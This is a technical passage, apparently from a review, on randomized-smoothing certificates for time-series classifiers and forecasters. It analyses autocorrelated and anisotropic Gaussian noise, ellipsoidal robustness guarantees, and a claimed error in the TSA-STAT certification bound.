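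Masking also lowered LSTM-FCN's accuracy on CricketX at every noise level, by 1.3 to 5.4 points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to recurrent networks' sensitivity to missing values, whereas a convolution can fill a gap from neighbouring steps. That can only be part of the explanation, since on SyntheticControl at σ = 1.6 scattered masks reduced LSTM-FCN's accuracy to 85.7%, a much smaller loss than InceptionTime's. On CBF at the same noise level, they raised LSTM-FCN's accuracy from 88.4% to 93.3%.

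On ChlorineConcentration, the benefit of adding masks levelled off at about five scattered masks or ten segment masks. On CricketX, removing a larger share of the time steps reduced certified accuracy, especially when the missing steps were scattered.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifiers

Certificates give a lower limit on robustness, and attacks give an upper limit. Dong and colleagues attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the model's error and keeps the total change within an ℓ₂ size of ε. At σ = 0.4, the attacks succeeded this often:

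| Classifier | Chlorine-Concentration, ε = 0.25 | Chlorine-Concentration, ε = 1.00 | CricketX, ε = 0.25 | CricketX, ε = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 98% | 100% | 22% | 67% |
| Smoothed, single network | 55% | 96% | 12% | 32% |
| Smoothed, deep ensemble | 35% | 93% | 8% | 25% |
| Smoothed, scattered masks | 24% | 84% | 10% | 33% |
| Smoothed, segment masks | 26% | 87% | 9% | 39% |

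Smoothing roughly halves the attack's success rate on CricketX at both perturbation sizes. On ChlorineConcentration, it helps against the smaller perturbation but gives the single network almost no protection at ε = 1.00. Masks improve on the single network for ChlorineConcentration. For CricketX, they help at ε = 0.25 but not at ε = 1.00, where segment masks do worse than no masks. No certificate at σ = 0.4 reaches 1.00, so the results in the ε = 1.00 column only show that this attack failed on the remaining series.

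The attack success rate must exclude series that the model already mislabels, because with scattered masks every network gets over 40% of ChlorineConcentration wrong at σ = 0.4 without any attack, while the reported success rate at ε = 0.25 is 24%. If the rate covers only correctly classified series, about 27% of the test set stays correct under attack with the single network and about 44% with scattered masks.

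This improves on the single network, but a classifier can have a low attack success rate, or a large average radius, without being accurate. For example, no attack can change the output of a classifier that always returns the same label. If the most common class makes up about 54% of ChlorineConcentration, always choosing it would be correct under attack more often than either smoothed model at ε = 0.25.

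### Forecasts under noise

Forecasting models also take time series as inputs, and smoothing lowers their accuracy only slightly in most published tests. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) smoothed DeepAR, a network that forecasts by sampling many possible continuations of a series. They added noise to the input before sampling each continuation, then combined the results. Their certificate limits how far a small perturbation can move the predicted distribution, since a forecast has no winning label to protect.

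In the experiments, the noise is independent at each step but proportional to the value there: each x_t becomes x_t(1 + ζ_t), where ζ_t has standard deviation σ. The attack size η is the ℓ₂ norm of the proportional changes, so η = 1 could double one value or change each of 100 values by 10%. For exchange rates, with smoothing at σ = 0.5 and training noise at 0.1, the total error as a share of the true values was:

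| Forecast and attack size | Original model | Smoothing only | Noise training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead, no attack | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 1 step ahead, η = 1 | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.124 |
| 30 steps ahead, no attack | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 30 steps ahead, η = 1 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |

Without an attack, smoothing alone nearly doubles the forecast error one step ahead and changes it less 30 steps ahead. A plausible reason is that the next exchange rate depends heavily on the last one, and a network cannot reduce the noise on a single value by averaging over earlier steps. Noise training lowers the 30-step error even without an attack. It also provides most of the protection against attacks, and smoothing adds a modest amount more.

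The pattern was similar on M4-Daily, a collection of daily series. The one-step error without an attack rose from 0.018 to 0.028 with both methods, while the error at 14 steps fell from 0.062 to 0.055. Yoon and colleagues also found that noise training alone improved unattacked forecasts over the full forecast period for exchange rates, road traffic and electricity use.

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, tested smoothing on DeepVAR, which forecasts several related series together. Their attacker alters the history of some of the other series but not the target. The researchers again used noise proportional to each value and measured accuracy by weighted quantile loss, which scores the predicted range as well as its centre. Lower values are better.

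With no attack, training with noise reduced the loss on road traffic from 0.228 to 0.157, and smoothing the same model reduced it to 0.153. On electricity use, training with noise reduced the loss from 0.285 to 0.229, and smoothing reduced it to 0.218. Smoothing therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but it offered little defence against broad attacks. When the attacker could alter all nine other electricity series, the loss was 0.828 for the original model and 0.833 for the smoothed one. Training against simulated attacks reduced the loss to 0.750.

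The guarantee is also informative only for small perturbations. For d series, Liu and colleagues prove that a perturbation δ changes the cumulative probabilities of the smoothed forecast by at most √d‖δ‖/σ. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so with ten series the bound is uninformative once ‖δ‖ reaches about 0.32σ.

These forecasting results are weak evidence about classifiers. A smoothed forecast averages the forecasts made from noisy copies of the input, which removes some of the errors that noise introduces. If a forecast were a weighted sum of past values, zero-mean noise would leave its average unchanged at any σ. A smoothed classifier labels each noisy copy before the vote, so its errors do not cancel in this way.

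### Classifying gas spectra

An absorption spectrum is also an ordered sequence, but its steps are frequencies of radiation instead of moments in time. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments* (Sy, 2025) includes work first published in 2024 on identifying 12 organic compounds from spectra of 229 values. A spectrum's lines broaden as gas pressure rises, so a classifier trained at one pressure may fail at another.

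Sy trained the base classifier on each compound at a single pressure, using 1,000 altered versions of each spectrum with added noise, shifted baselines and broadened lines. The classifier was 81.7% accurate on 591 simulated spectra at many pressures. Voting over altered copies of each test spectrum raised this to 99%. On 36 laboratory spectra, voting reduced errors from 18 to one.

This gain may come from making the test inputs resemble the training data, since the base classifier learned from altered spectra and then had to label unaltered ones. The vote also varied the baselines and line widths, which the Gaussian certificate does not cover, so the gain does not measure the effect of independent Gaussian noise alone. In the certification tests, which used 1,000 copies, raising σ extended the certified radii and lowered accuracy at small radii, the same trade-off Cohen and colleagues found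 on images.

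## The guarantee when the noise is autocorrelated

Noise shaped to the signal might preserve detail that independent noise hides. Cohen and colleagues' radius formula does not apply directly to such noise, but a change of coordinates extends it to any Gaussian noise N(0, Σ). The guaranteed region is then an ellipsoid, which extends further than a ball in some directions and less far in others.

### From a ball to an ellipsoid

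Suppose Σ is positive definite, meaning the noise has some variance in every direction of input space. Then Σ has a square root Σ^(1/2) with an inverse Σ^(−1/2). Multiplying the noise by Σ^(−1/2), which is called whitening, removes its correlations and gives it variance 1 at every step.

Now whiten the input as well, and write u = Σ^(−1/2)x. Let h be the classifier that reverses the whitening and then applies f, so that h(u) = f(Σ^(1/2)u). If z is independent noise with variance 1, then ε = Σ^(1/2)z has covariance Σ, and h(u + z) = f(x + ε). Smoothing h with independent noise therefore produces the same votes as smoothing f with correlated noise. The standard result protects h against every change to u that is shorter than

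r = ½( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

A perturbation δ of the original series changes u by Σ^(−1/2)δ, which has length √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The smoothed prediction therefore holds for every δ with

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < r.

The left side, the Mahalanobis distance, measures a perturbation's size relative to the noise in that direction. The right side, the gap r, depends only on the votes, and with two labels it equals Φ⁻¹(p_A). For independent noise the left side is ‖δ‖/σ, so the guarantee reduces to the ordinary radius. The ellipsoid is the largest region that the vote probabilities alone can certify, because whitening is reversible and so the proof by Cohen and colleagues for independent noise also applies here.

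*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula by bounding how fast Φ⁻¹(p_A) can change as the input moves. The proof holds for any positive definite Σ, but in practice the paper used only diagonal matrices, so the noise could differ in variance between pixels but was uncorrelated. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) derives the guarantee differently for diagonal Σ and allows the noise to have a non-zero mean. The mean does not appear in the formula, but it can change p_A.

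Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, state a two-label version for a full covariance matrix. On the right-hand side, they replace Φ⁻¹(p_A) with the difference between two quantiles of the χ distribution, which describes the length of a Gaussian vector. This difference is never larger than Φ⁻¹(p_A). For 31 features and p_A = 0.9, it is 0.93 instead of 1.28, which makes the guarantee over a quarter smaller.

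### The smallest eigenvalue sets the ordinary radius

An example with two time steps shows the shape of the ellipsoid. Suppose the noise has variance 1 at each step and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The noise usually moves both steps up or down together, and its variance in that direction is 1.9. It rarely moves them in opposite directions, and its variance in that direction is 0.1. These two directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

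The guarantee reaches a distance r√λ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. At p_A = 0.9, it covers shifts of size up to 1.77 when both steps move in the same direction, but only up to 0.41 when they move in opposite directions. Independent noise with the same p_A would cover both kinds of shift up to 1.28.

An attacker who may use any perturbation of a given ℓ₂ size will choose the direction with the shortest reach. The largest ordinary ball inside the ellipsoid therefore has radius

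R = r√λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For diagonal Σ, √λ_min is the smallest standard deviation at any single time step or pixel, and Hong and Hong prove the rule in this form.

Correlation always lowers λ_min when the variance per step is fixed. The eigenvalues of Σ average to the mean variance per step, so if some rise above σ², others must fall below it. At equal variance and equal p_A, autocorrelated noise therefore gives a smaller ball than independent noise, and only a higher p_A can make up the difference.

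### AR(1) noise

The simplest autocorrelated noise is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus fresh independent noise:

ε₁ = σz₁, and ε_t = φε_{t−1} + σ√(1 − φ²) z_t for t = 2, …, T,

where the z_t are independent draws from N(0, 1). The factor √(1 − φ²) keeps the variance at σ² at every step. Values k steps apart have correlation φᵏ. A programmer can switch from independent to AR(1) noise by changing one line of the sampling code, although the base classifier then needs training on the new noise.

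The expected power spectrum is

S(ω) = σ²(1 − φ²) / (1 − 2φ cos ω + φ²),

where ω is the frequency in radians per step, from 0 for a constant to π for a wave that reverses at every step. Independent noise would have S(ω) = σ² throughout. For a long series, the eigenvectors of Σ are close to waves, and the eigenvalues are close to the values of S at their frequencies.

With φ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the eigenvalues of the noise covariance matrix for a long series range from about 1/19 for the fastest oscillation to about 19 for the slowest. Since √19 ≈ 4.4, the guarantee at equal p_A extends 4.4 times as far as under independent noise against the slowest perturbations, but only 1/4.4 as far against the fastest. A series of 100 steps is already close to these limits, with eigenvalues from 0.053 to 17.9.

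The noise spectrum equals σ², the flat level of independent noise, where cos ω = φ. For φ = 0.9, this is a wave with a period of about 14 steps. The guarantee covers larger perturbations than under independent noise only for slower waves, which make up the lowest 14% of the frequency range. Raising φ to 0.99 increases the largest gain in perturbation size from a factor of 4.4 to 14, but only waves with periods above 44 steps benefit.

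The Mahalanobis distance is easy to compute for AR(1) noise, because it depends on how far each value of δ departs from φ times the one before:

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = ( δ₁² + Σ_{t≥2} (δ_t − φδ_{t−1})² / (1 − φ²) ) / σ².

In this formula the second Σ is an ordinary sum over time steps. For a series of 100 steps with σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the guarantee covers perturbations up to these heights:

| Shape of the perturbation | Independent noise | AR(1) noise, φ = 0.9 |
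|---|---|---|
| Constant offset at every step | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Wave with 2 cycles (breathing in the belt recording) | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Wave with 12 cycles (heartbeat in the belt recording) | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Spike at one step | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Sign reversed at every step | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The allowance for the spike falls by two thirds because a single sharp change contains all frequencies equally. Calibration drift in a sensor would fall under the first row, and a brief electrical fault under the fourth.

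### Accuracy can rise or fall

These comparisons hold p_A fixed, but a change of noise also changes how well the base classifier recognises the copies. The accuracy limit for two known signals, Φ(½√(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)), shows how large the effect can be. Take two signals whose difference s has ‖s‖² = 2, and keep σ = 1. The best possible accuracy and the resulting reach of the guarantee are:

| Noise | How the classes differ | Best accuracy on noisy copies | Reach against the slowest perturbation | Reach against the fastest |
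|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Any way | 76% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.9 | Fastest oscillation | 99.9% | 13.4 | 0.71 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.9 | Slowest oscillation | 56% | 0.71 | 0.04 |

If the classes differ in the fastest oscillation, AR(1) noise adds very little to that oscillation. Compared with independent noise, the guaranteed radius stays the same against fast perturbations and grows almost twentyfold against slow ones. If the classes differ in the slowest oscillation, most of the noise is in that oscillation, and AR(1) noise does worse than independent noise. Accuracy drops almost to chance, and the guaranteed radius shrinks or stays the same in every direction.

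In the belt recording, changing from independent to AR(1) noise at σ = 1 raises the best accuracy for detecting the heartbeat from 86.8% to 96.4%, because the noise has less power at the heartbeat's frequency. The same change lowers the best accuracy for detecting breathing from over 99.9% to 95.8%.

The classifier recognizes the heartbeat better under autocorrelated noise, but the ordinary certified radius is smaller. The gap r rises from 1.12 to 1.80, while √λ_min falls from 1 to 0.23, so the radius shrinks from 1.12 to 0.41. In general, r must be 4.4 times as large under AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 to give the same radius as independent noise with the same variance. With 100,000 copies, r cannot exceed 3.8, so once p_A under independent noise is above about 81%, even a unanimous vote under the AR(1) noise cannot match that radius.

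*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to tasks with many outputs, such as labelling every pixel of an image. For each group of pixels, it adds little noise to the nearby part of the image, which matters most for those labels, and more noise further away. This preserves accuracy while providing robustness in the regions that matter less. Part of the gain comes from the attacker having to divide one perturbation among many outputs with different weak points. A time-series classifier that returns a single label lacks this advantage, so its gain has to come from the shape of the noise alone.

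The counterpart for time series is to put the noise at frequencies the classifier does not need. AR(1) noise does this when the classes differ in fast detail against a slowly changing background. On ChlorineConcentration, the missing detail may be fast or slow, so AR(1) noise could help or hurt.

### A linear classifier gains nothing in ordinary radius

For a linear classifier, a short proof rules out any improvement in the ordinary ball. Let f return one label when wᵀx + b is positive and the other when it is negative. The noise affects the decision only through wᵀε, which is normal with mean zero and variance wᵀΣw. The gap is therefore

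r = |wᵀx + b| / √(wᵀΣw),

and the largest ball has radius √λ_min · r. No direction has less noise than λ_min, so wᵀΣw is at least λ_min‖w‖². Substituting this gives

√λ_min · r ≤ |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖.

The right side is the distance from x to the decision boundary, which no valid certificate can exceed. Cohen and colleagues show that independent noise certifies exactly this distance at every σ. Correlated noise certifies the full distance only when w points in a direction of least noise. With AR(1) noise, such a classifier responds only to the fastest oscillation.

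The ellipsoid is exact for a linear classifier, since it touches the decision boundary. It touches in the direction Σw, usually at a point farther away than the nearest boundary point, which lies in the direction w. The loss comes from shrinking the ellipsoid to a ball to state a single radius.

Choosing a new linear rule for AR(1) noise doesn't remove the loss. The best such rule for the heartbeat has a boundary 1.09 from each signal, slightly closer than the 1.12 of the best rule for independent noise. The certified ball still has a radius of only 0.41.

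### Where a gain can come from

A non-linear base classifier can have faults that cause errors under independent noise but not under correlated noise. For example, a two-label classifier might mislabel a series in two situations. The first is when the series falls in a narrow strip left over from training, where the size of the slowest wave is within 0.7 of its value in x. The second is when the series crosses a genuine class boundary, which happens when its fastest wave moves by more than 0.7 in one direction.

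Under independent noise, let q = Φ(0.7/σ) be the share of copies that stay on the correct side of the class boundary. The share that leaves the strip is 2(1 − q), so the correct label receives 2q(1 − q) of the votes. This is never more than one half, so no σ gives the correct label a majority. AR(1) noise with σ = 1 and φ = 0.9 moves the slow wave far enough for 87% of copies to leave the strip but hardly moves the fast wave, so the correct label receives about 87% of the votes, and the certified ball has radius 0.26.

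Eiras and colleagues also found such a gain on images. They chose a separate diagonal Σ for each image and obtained larger ordinary balls than with the best independent noise for that image. To explain the gain, they compared the two factors in the radius for one set of CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest standard deviation was distributed much like the σ of the independent noise, but the gap r was clearly larger. They concluded that the reshaped noise followed the decision boundaries better and so produced more one-sided votes.

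The gain depended on fitting the noise to each input. Using the average of the fitted matrices for every image gave much lower robustness than fitting each image individually. This was expected, because the decision boundary lies in different directions around different images. Using one AR(1) covariance for a whole dataset carries the same risk, unless the class evidence in most of its series lies at similar frequencies.

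Even for non-linear models, the ordinary ball is never out of reach of independent noise. Any noise N(0, Σ) is the sum of independent noise with variance λ_min and a separate noise with covariance Σ − λ_min I. Suppose we build the separate noise into the base classifier, so that it adds a fresh draw to each copy before labelling it. Smoothing this new classifier with independent noise at σ = √λ_min gives the same votes, the same prediction and the same ball. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues permits this because it covers base classifiers that make random choices of their own. (By the same theorem, the masks of Dong and colleagues could also vary at random from copy to copy, so they do not have to stay fixed.)

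In the strip example, the repair comes from randomly perturbing the slow wave, and a developer could add that step to the model while keeping independent smoothing noise at σ = 0.23. By the same argument, the best classifier under N(0, Σ) can be no more accurate than the best one under independent noise with variance λ_min, since a classifier under the independent noise could add the remaining noise itself. AR(1) noise at σ = 1 should therefore be compared with independent noise at σ = 0.23 as well as at σ = 1. Its advantage over the weaker noise is that its guarantee extends farther in slow directions.

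That advantage is largest when the number of noisy copies limits the radius. With 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote, independent noise at σ = 0.23 certifies a radius of at most 0.87 in every direction. If the vote stays unanimous under AR(1) noise at σ = 1, the certified radius is still 0.87 against the fastest perturbations but 16.6 against the slowest, an increase that extra copies could not produce.

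The larger radius for slow perturbations helps only if those are the perturbations that matter. Suppose the threat model allows nothing faster than one cycle in 50 steps, as with gradual sensor drift. The smallest relevant eigenvalue is then about 7.9, at that frequency, and at equal p_A the radius is 2.8 times that of independent noise with the same variance.

Independent noise can also certify a larger radius under such a threat model if we measure the gradient of the vote share as well as the share itself. The gradient describes how the share changes as the input moves slightly in each direction. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses it to derive a radius for perturbations confined to a chosen subspace, such as the space of slow waves. The standard proof assumes the worst case, a decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. If the measured gradient lies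 mostly outside the slow subspace, that worst case is impossible for a slow perturbation, so the radius can be larger.

For a linear classifier, an exact vote share and gradient determine the boundary completely, so independent noise would certify the true distance in every slow direction. However, the method has to estimate the gradient as well as the vote share from noisy copies, and it finds the radius by solving equations numerically instead of using a simple formula. Still, a study that claims autocorrelated noise helps against slow attacks should include this method in the comparison.

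### Smoother noise and directions without noise

AR(1) noise is fairly rough because it contains some fresh noise at every step. Gaussian-process noise, which Koohfar used on forecasts, can be much smoother. A common version gives values k steps apart the correlation exp(−k²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets the length of the bumps. With ℓ = 2, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.88, almost the same as AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9. In a long series, though, the smallest eigenvalue is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so at equal p_A the ordinary radius is about 6,000 times smaller than with independent noise, compared with 4.4 times smaller for AR(1).

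The guarantee therefore depends on how much noise there is at the frequency with the least, which the correlation between neighbours predicts poorly. Adding independent noise with variance τ² raises every eigenvalue by τ², so the guarantee reaches at least rτ in every direction. If 1% of the variance is independent, the ball's radius is at least a tenth of what fully independent noise would give with the same vote.

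Band-limited noise contains no frequencies above a chosen cutoff. If it spreads its variance evenly over the lowest fifth of the frequencies, its covariance has eigenvalues of 5 inside that band and 0 outside it. At equal p_A, the certified radius for perturbations inside the band is then 2.2 times that of independent noise, but there is no guarantee for perturbations outside the band.

A covariance matrix Σ with zero eigenvalues has no inverse, so the whitening argument fails. When the noise is made only of slow waves, a perturbation with any fast component, however small, moves every noisy copy to a point that no copy of x could have reached. The votes for x contain no information about how f labels those points, and f might give all of them a different label. The certificate holds only for perturbations that lie exactly within the noise's frequency band. Even rounding a slow drift to two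 decimal places would take it outside that band, because rounding errors contain fast components.

Smoothing in a lower-dimensional space is a different method from adding singular noise, although both leave some directions without noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes a 2022 approach that reduces the input's dimension and then adds Gaussian noise in the smaller space. The reduction removes any part of a perturbation that lies outside this space, so the certified region grows in the removed directions. Singular noise alone leaves the fast part of the input in place, where it can still change the output of f.

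### Direct evidence

No one appears to have published an experiment that certifies a time-series classifier with autocorrelated smoothing noise. Dong and colleagues name designing the noise distribution as one of two main ways to improve smoothing, but they pursued the other, improving the base classifier. The 2026 certificate in *Fortifying Time Series* also relies on independent noise. The effects of AR(1), Gaussian-process and band-limited noise described here are therefore mathematical results that have not been measured on trained networks.

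The closest measured case is a spam detector. Erdemir and colleagues used 31 numerical features of Twitter accounts, such as the number of followers and of messages per day, many of which are correlated. They trained one network against perturbations from an ordinary ball and another against perturbations from an ellipsoid shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts. They then certified both with independent noise and with noise that had the covariance of the data. The share of samples certified was:

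| Smoothing noise | Trained against a ball | Trained against an ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| Covariance of all accounts | 65.7% | 85.3% |
| Covariance of legitimate accounts | 66.5% | 90.1% |

Correlated noise certified more samples than independent noise for both networks, but its guarantee covers an ellipsoid of perturbations instead of a ball. The average perturbation size was 2.8 in both cases, but the ellipsoid allows larger changes where accounts vary a lot and smaller ones where they vary little. The higher shares therefore do not show that a ball of any size became easier to certify. Training also explains part of the difference, since the second network did better even with independent noise.

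Account features have no order in time, so the result carries over to time series only by analogy. Slow changes dominate the covariance of most recorded signals, so noise with the same covariance would also be slow. In the belt recording, such noise would put about 95% of its variance at the breathing frequency. It would barely affect a classifier that relies on the heartbeat but would obscure most of the information used by one that relies on breathing.

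## Methods that fit the shape of the noise to the data

The ellipsoidal guarantee holds for any positive definite noise covariance Σ, provided that Σ is the same for every input. Some published methods meet this condition, while others recompute Σ for each input and need a further argument to make the guarantee valid.

### TSA-STAT and correlation between channels

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, designed a certificate specifically for time series. Their framework, TSA-STAT, is mainly an attack that replaces a series X with a polynomial such as a₀ + a₁X + a₂X². It searches for coefficients that change the predicted label but keep summary statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, close to the original values. The altered series is still the original plus a perturbation, so an ordinary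 ℓ₂ certificate covers this attack whenever the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm is smaller than the certified radius.

Belkhouja and Doppa prefer statistics to ℓ₂ distance because two series can be close in ℓ₂ and still belong to different classes. In ChlorineConcentration they found such pairs at a distance of 0.3 or less. If a classifier labels both series in such a pair correctly, their true radii add up to at most 0.3. At a distance of 0.3, the two-signal limit is 93% for σ = 0.1, 65% for σ = 0.4 and 54% for σ = 1.6. These pairs support the idea that small class differences explain the dataset's large loss of accuracy under noise, but the evidence is not conclusive, because Belkhouja and Doppa report similar findings for most of their other datasets and do not count the pairs.

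The algorithm takes a series with n channels and T time steps and classifies two sets of noisy copies, one with noise from N(μ_P, Σ), where μ_P shifts the mean of each channel, and one with noise from N(0, Σ). If the most common class differs between the two sets, the algorithm does not certify the series. Otherwise it uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to calculate how large a shift could be without changing the most common class. Li and colleagues had done the same for independent noise.

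Because μ_P has one entry per channel, Σ must be an n-by-n matrix that links channels. Belkhouja and Doppa do not specify how noise values at different time steps are related. Noise drawn afresh at every step would have no autocorrelation, while a single draw repeated at every step would be a constant offset. Six of their nine datasets have only one channel, so Σ is a single number for those datasets. They generate Σ as a random matrix with a chosen value on the diagonal instead of fitting it to the data. TSA-STAT therefore provides no evidence about noise shaped to a signal's autocorrelation.

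Correlation between channels could still be useful. Suppose the three axes of a motion sensor receive noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The noise then has variance 2 along changes that affect all axes equally and 0.5 along differences between axes. Classes distinguished by those differences become easier to recognise, and at equal p_A the certified radius shrinks by only 29%. If the noise also follows an AR(1) process over time with φ = 0.9, the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices multiply. The smallest is then about 0.026, and the radius is about a sixth of what independent noise gives.

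### An error in the TSA-STAT bound

The published formula divides by the noise variance where it should multiply. The Rényi divergence of order α between N(μ, Σ) and N(0, Σ) is

(α/2) μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

but the proof uses Σ in place of Σ⁻¹. As a result, the bound gets smaller as the noise gets larger, even if the votes stay the same. The error is also in the journal version by Belkhouja and Doppa, and a 2023 conference summary by Belkhouja and Doppa repeats the theorem unchanged.

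A simple classifier that labels a one-channel series by whether its mean exceeds a threshold shows the effect. The noise is a single random offset with variance 0.1, added to every step. If 90% of the noisy copies get the top label, the mean of the series is 0.41 from the threshold, and any larger offset towards the threshold changes the smoothed prediction. The published formula certifies offsets up to about 3.3. If the noise is instead drawn independently at each of 100 steps, the mismatch is worse, because the noise mostly averages out and the mean is only 0.041 from the threshold.

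A later step in the proof replaces μᵀΣμ with the largest squared shift times the sum of all entries of Σ. This is valid if no entry is negative. For two channels with variance 1, a correlation of −0.9, and shifts of 1 and −1, the replacement equals 0.2, but μᵀΣμ is 3.8.

The ellipsoidal guarantee provides a correct replacement. With fresh noise at every step, the prediction is safe against constant offsets of up to

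r √( λ_min / nT )

in every channel, where r is the gap from the votes and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If the noise is one draw repeated at every step, T drops out of the formula, but the guarantee then covers only constant offsets.

This correction affects the results that Belkhouja and Doppa report on WISDM, a set of phone acceleration recordings with three channels and 200 steps. Using 1,000 noisy copies and a value of 0.1 on the diagonal of Σ, they report 83% accuracy without a perturbation and a certified bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the data. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies supports a gap of at most 2.46 at a failure rate of 0.1%, so a valid bound could not exceed about 0.45 with a repeated draw or 0.03 with fresh noise. They also found that certified accuracy fell faster with larger noise and attributed this to unstable inputs, but the inverted formula would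 produce the same pattern even if the votes did not change.

When the vote is unanimous, the algorithm instead returns the size of the mean shift it tested, which was 0.01 in the WISDM setting. For a one-channel series with the same settings, it would therefore certify 0.01 if all 1,000 votes matched, but about 8.1 if 999 did. It also uses the observed vote shares directly, without the lower confidence bound that Cohen and colleagues require.

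### From the mean to other statistics

Even with the formula corrected, the theorem covers less than Belkhouja and Doppa claim. Its proof compares two noise distributions that differ by a constant shift in each channel, but they conclude that the prediction is safe for every series whose channel means are within δ of the original means. Every z-normalised series has a mean of zero, so their claim would require the classifier to give all z-normalised series of the same length the same label.

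They then derive bounds on other statistics from the bound on the mean. Adding a constant to a series leaves its standard deviation, skewness (the asymmetry of its distribution of values) and kurtosis (the weight of the distribution's extremes) unchanged. The theorem therefore gives no information about perturbations that change these statistics.

The proof for skewness does not account for this. It varies the mean while holding the values of the series fixed, although the mean is calculated from those values. The proof for kurtosis does the same and also makes an algebraic error by assuming that the average of (x_i − μ)⁴ always rises or always falls as μ increases. For a series that alternates between −1 and 1, the average is 1 + 6μ² + μ⁴, which falls until μ reaches zero and then rises.

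The root mean square measures a signal's overall size. Its square is the variance plus the squared mean, so it depends on the mean. For a series with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a certified mean shift of 0.1, the derived limit on the root mean square is √1.01, or about 1.005. A flat line at height 1 is within that limit, although its mean differs from the original by ten times the certified amount and it keeps none of the original shape.

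Combining the statistics does not solve the problem, because none of those used in the experiments depends on the order of the values. Shuffling a heart trace destroys the heartbeat pattern but does not change the mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis or root mean square. Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but left it out of the final set after testing how well their attack could keep each statistic close to its original value.

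### A covariance estimated from training data

Erdemir and colleagues set Σ from the training data and used the same matrix for every input, so the guarantee is sound. They tested the full covariance of Twitter account features and two diagonal versions, which add uncorrelated noise at different levels to different features. One diagonal version set the noise levels by each feature's correlation with the label, and the other used Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features.

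For the network trained against an ordinary ball, the diagonal versions certified 61.1% and 64.2% of samples. Adding correlation raised the better result by only about two points. For the network trained against an ellipsoid, the diagonal versions certified 67.1% and 71.3%, at least 14 points less than the full covariance. But the ellipsoid came from a full covariance, so the comparison favoured noise of that shape.

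Both diagonal versions add the most noise to the most informative features. The opposite would be better for accuracy alone, but this choice extends the guarantee where Erdemir and colleagues expect attackers to make the largest changes. For a time series, the same rule would add the most noise to the frequencies or time steps that distinguish the classes. This makes sense if an attacker is likely to target them and the classifier can still recognise them through the noise.

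Erdemir and colleagues also applied their ellipsoids to malware detection and credit risk, but only in adversarial training. On malicious PDF files, training with ellipsoids instead of ball-shaped perturbations raised the share of attacks detected from 87.4% to 92.9%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered files. These results are empirical and do not test smoothing with correlated noise.

A full covariance is harder to estimate for time series. CBF has 30 training series of 128 steps, so the estimated matrix has at most 29 non-zero eigenvalues. Noise with this covariance would leave at least 99 directions without noise, and the guarantee would not cover attacks along them. Sampling error remains a problem even when there are more series than steps. ChlorineConcentration has 467 training series of 166 steps. If its true covariance were the identity matrix, sampling error alone would spread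 the estimated eigenvalues from about 0.16 to 2.5.

Z-normalisation removes variance in another direction, the constant offset, because the values of each normalised series add up to zero. This holds however many series the developer collects. Noise with the same covariance as the data would therefore not protect the classifier against an offset added after normalisation. Adding a small amount of independent noise restores some protection in every direction.

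A simpler estimate assumes that the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart they are. The developer then estimates one number per lag, or a single φ for AR(1) noise. Even the 30 CBF series contain 3,810 pairs of neighbouring values from which to estimate φ. The assumption suits vibration recordings that start at arbitrary moments better than heartbeats aligned at their peaks, where the variance changes along the series. An inaccurate estimate makes the noise less well suited to the data, but the certificate remains valid because any fixed positive definite matrix is allowed.

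### Unequal noise without correlation

Hong and Hong use a diagonal Σ that differs from image to image, as ANCER does, but they generate it with a small neural network. The network takes an image and returns a mean and a variance for the noise at every pixel. They train it together with the base classifier to make the noisy copies easy to classify, and they constrain the smallest variance because it sets the ordinary radius.

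The noise mean can move an image away from a decision boundary and towards the centre of its class. Hong and Hong report that choosing both the mean and the variance raised the radius at a certified accuracy of 20% from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet. These figures assume that the noise chosen for an image stays the same when an attacker alters the image.

UCAN, a method for universal asymmetric randomization published in October 2025, extends unequal noise to distributions other than the Gaussian and to other measures of perturbation size. It relies on the same whitening step, applied to one coordinate at a time. Like the other diagonal methods, it makes the noise unequal across coordinates but does not correlate it between them.

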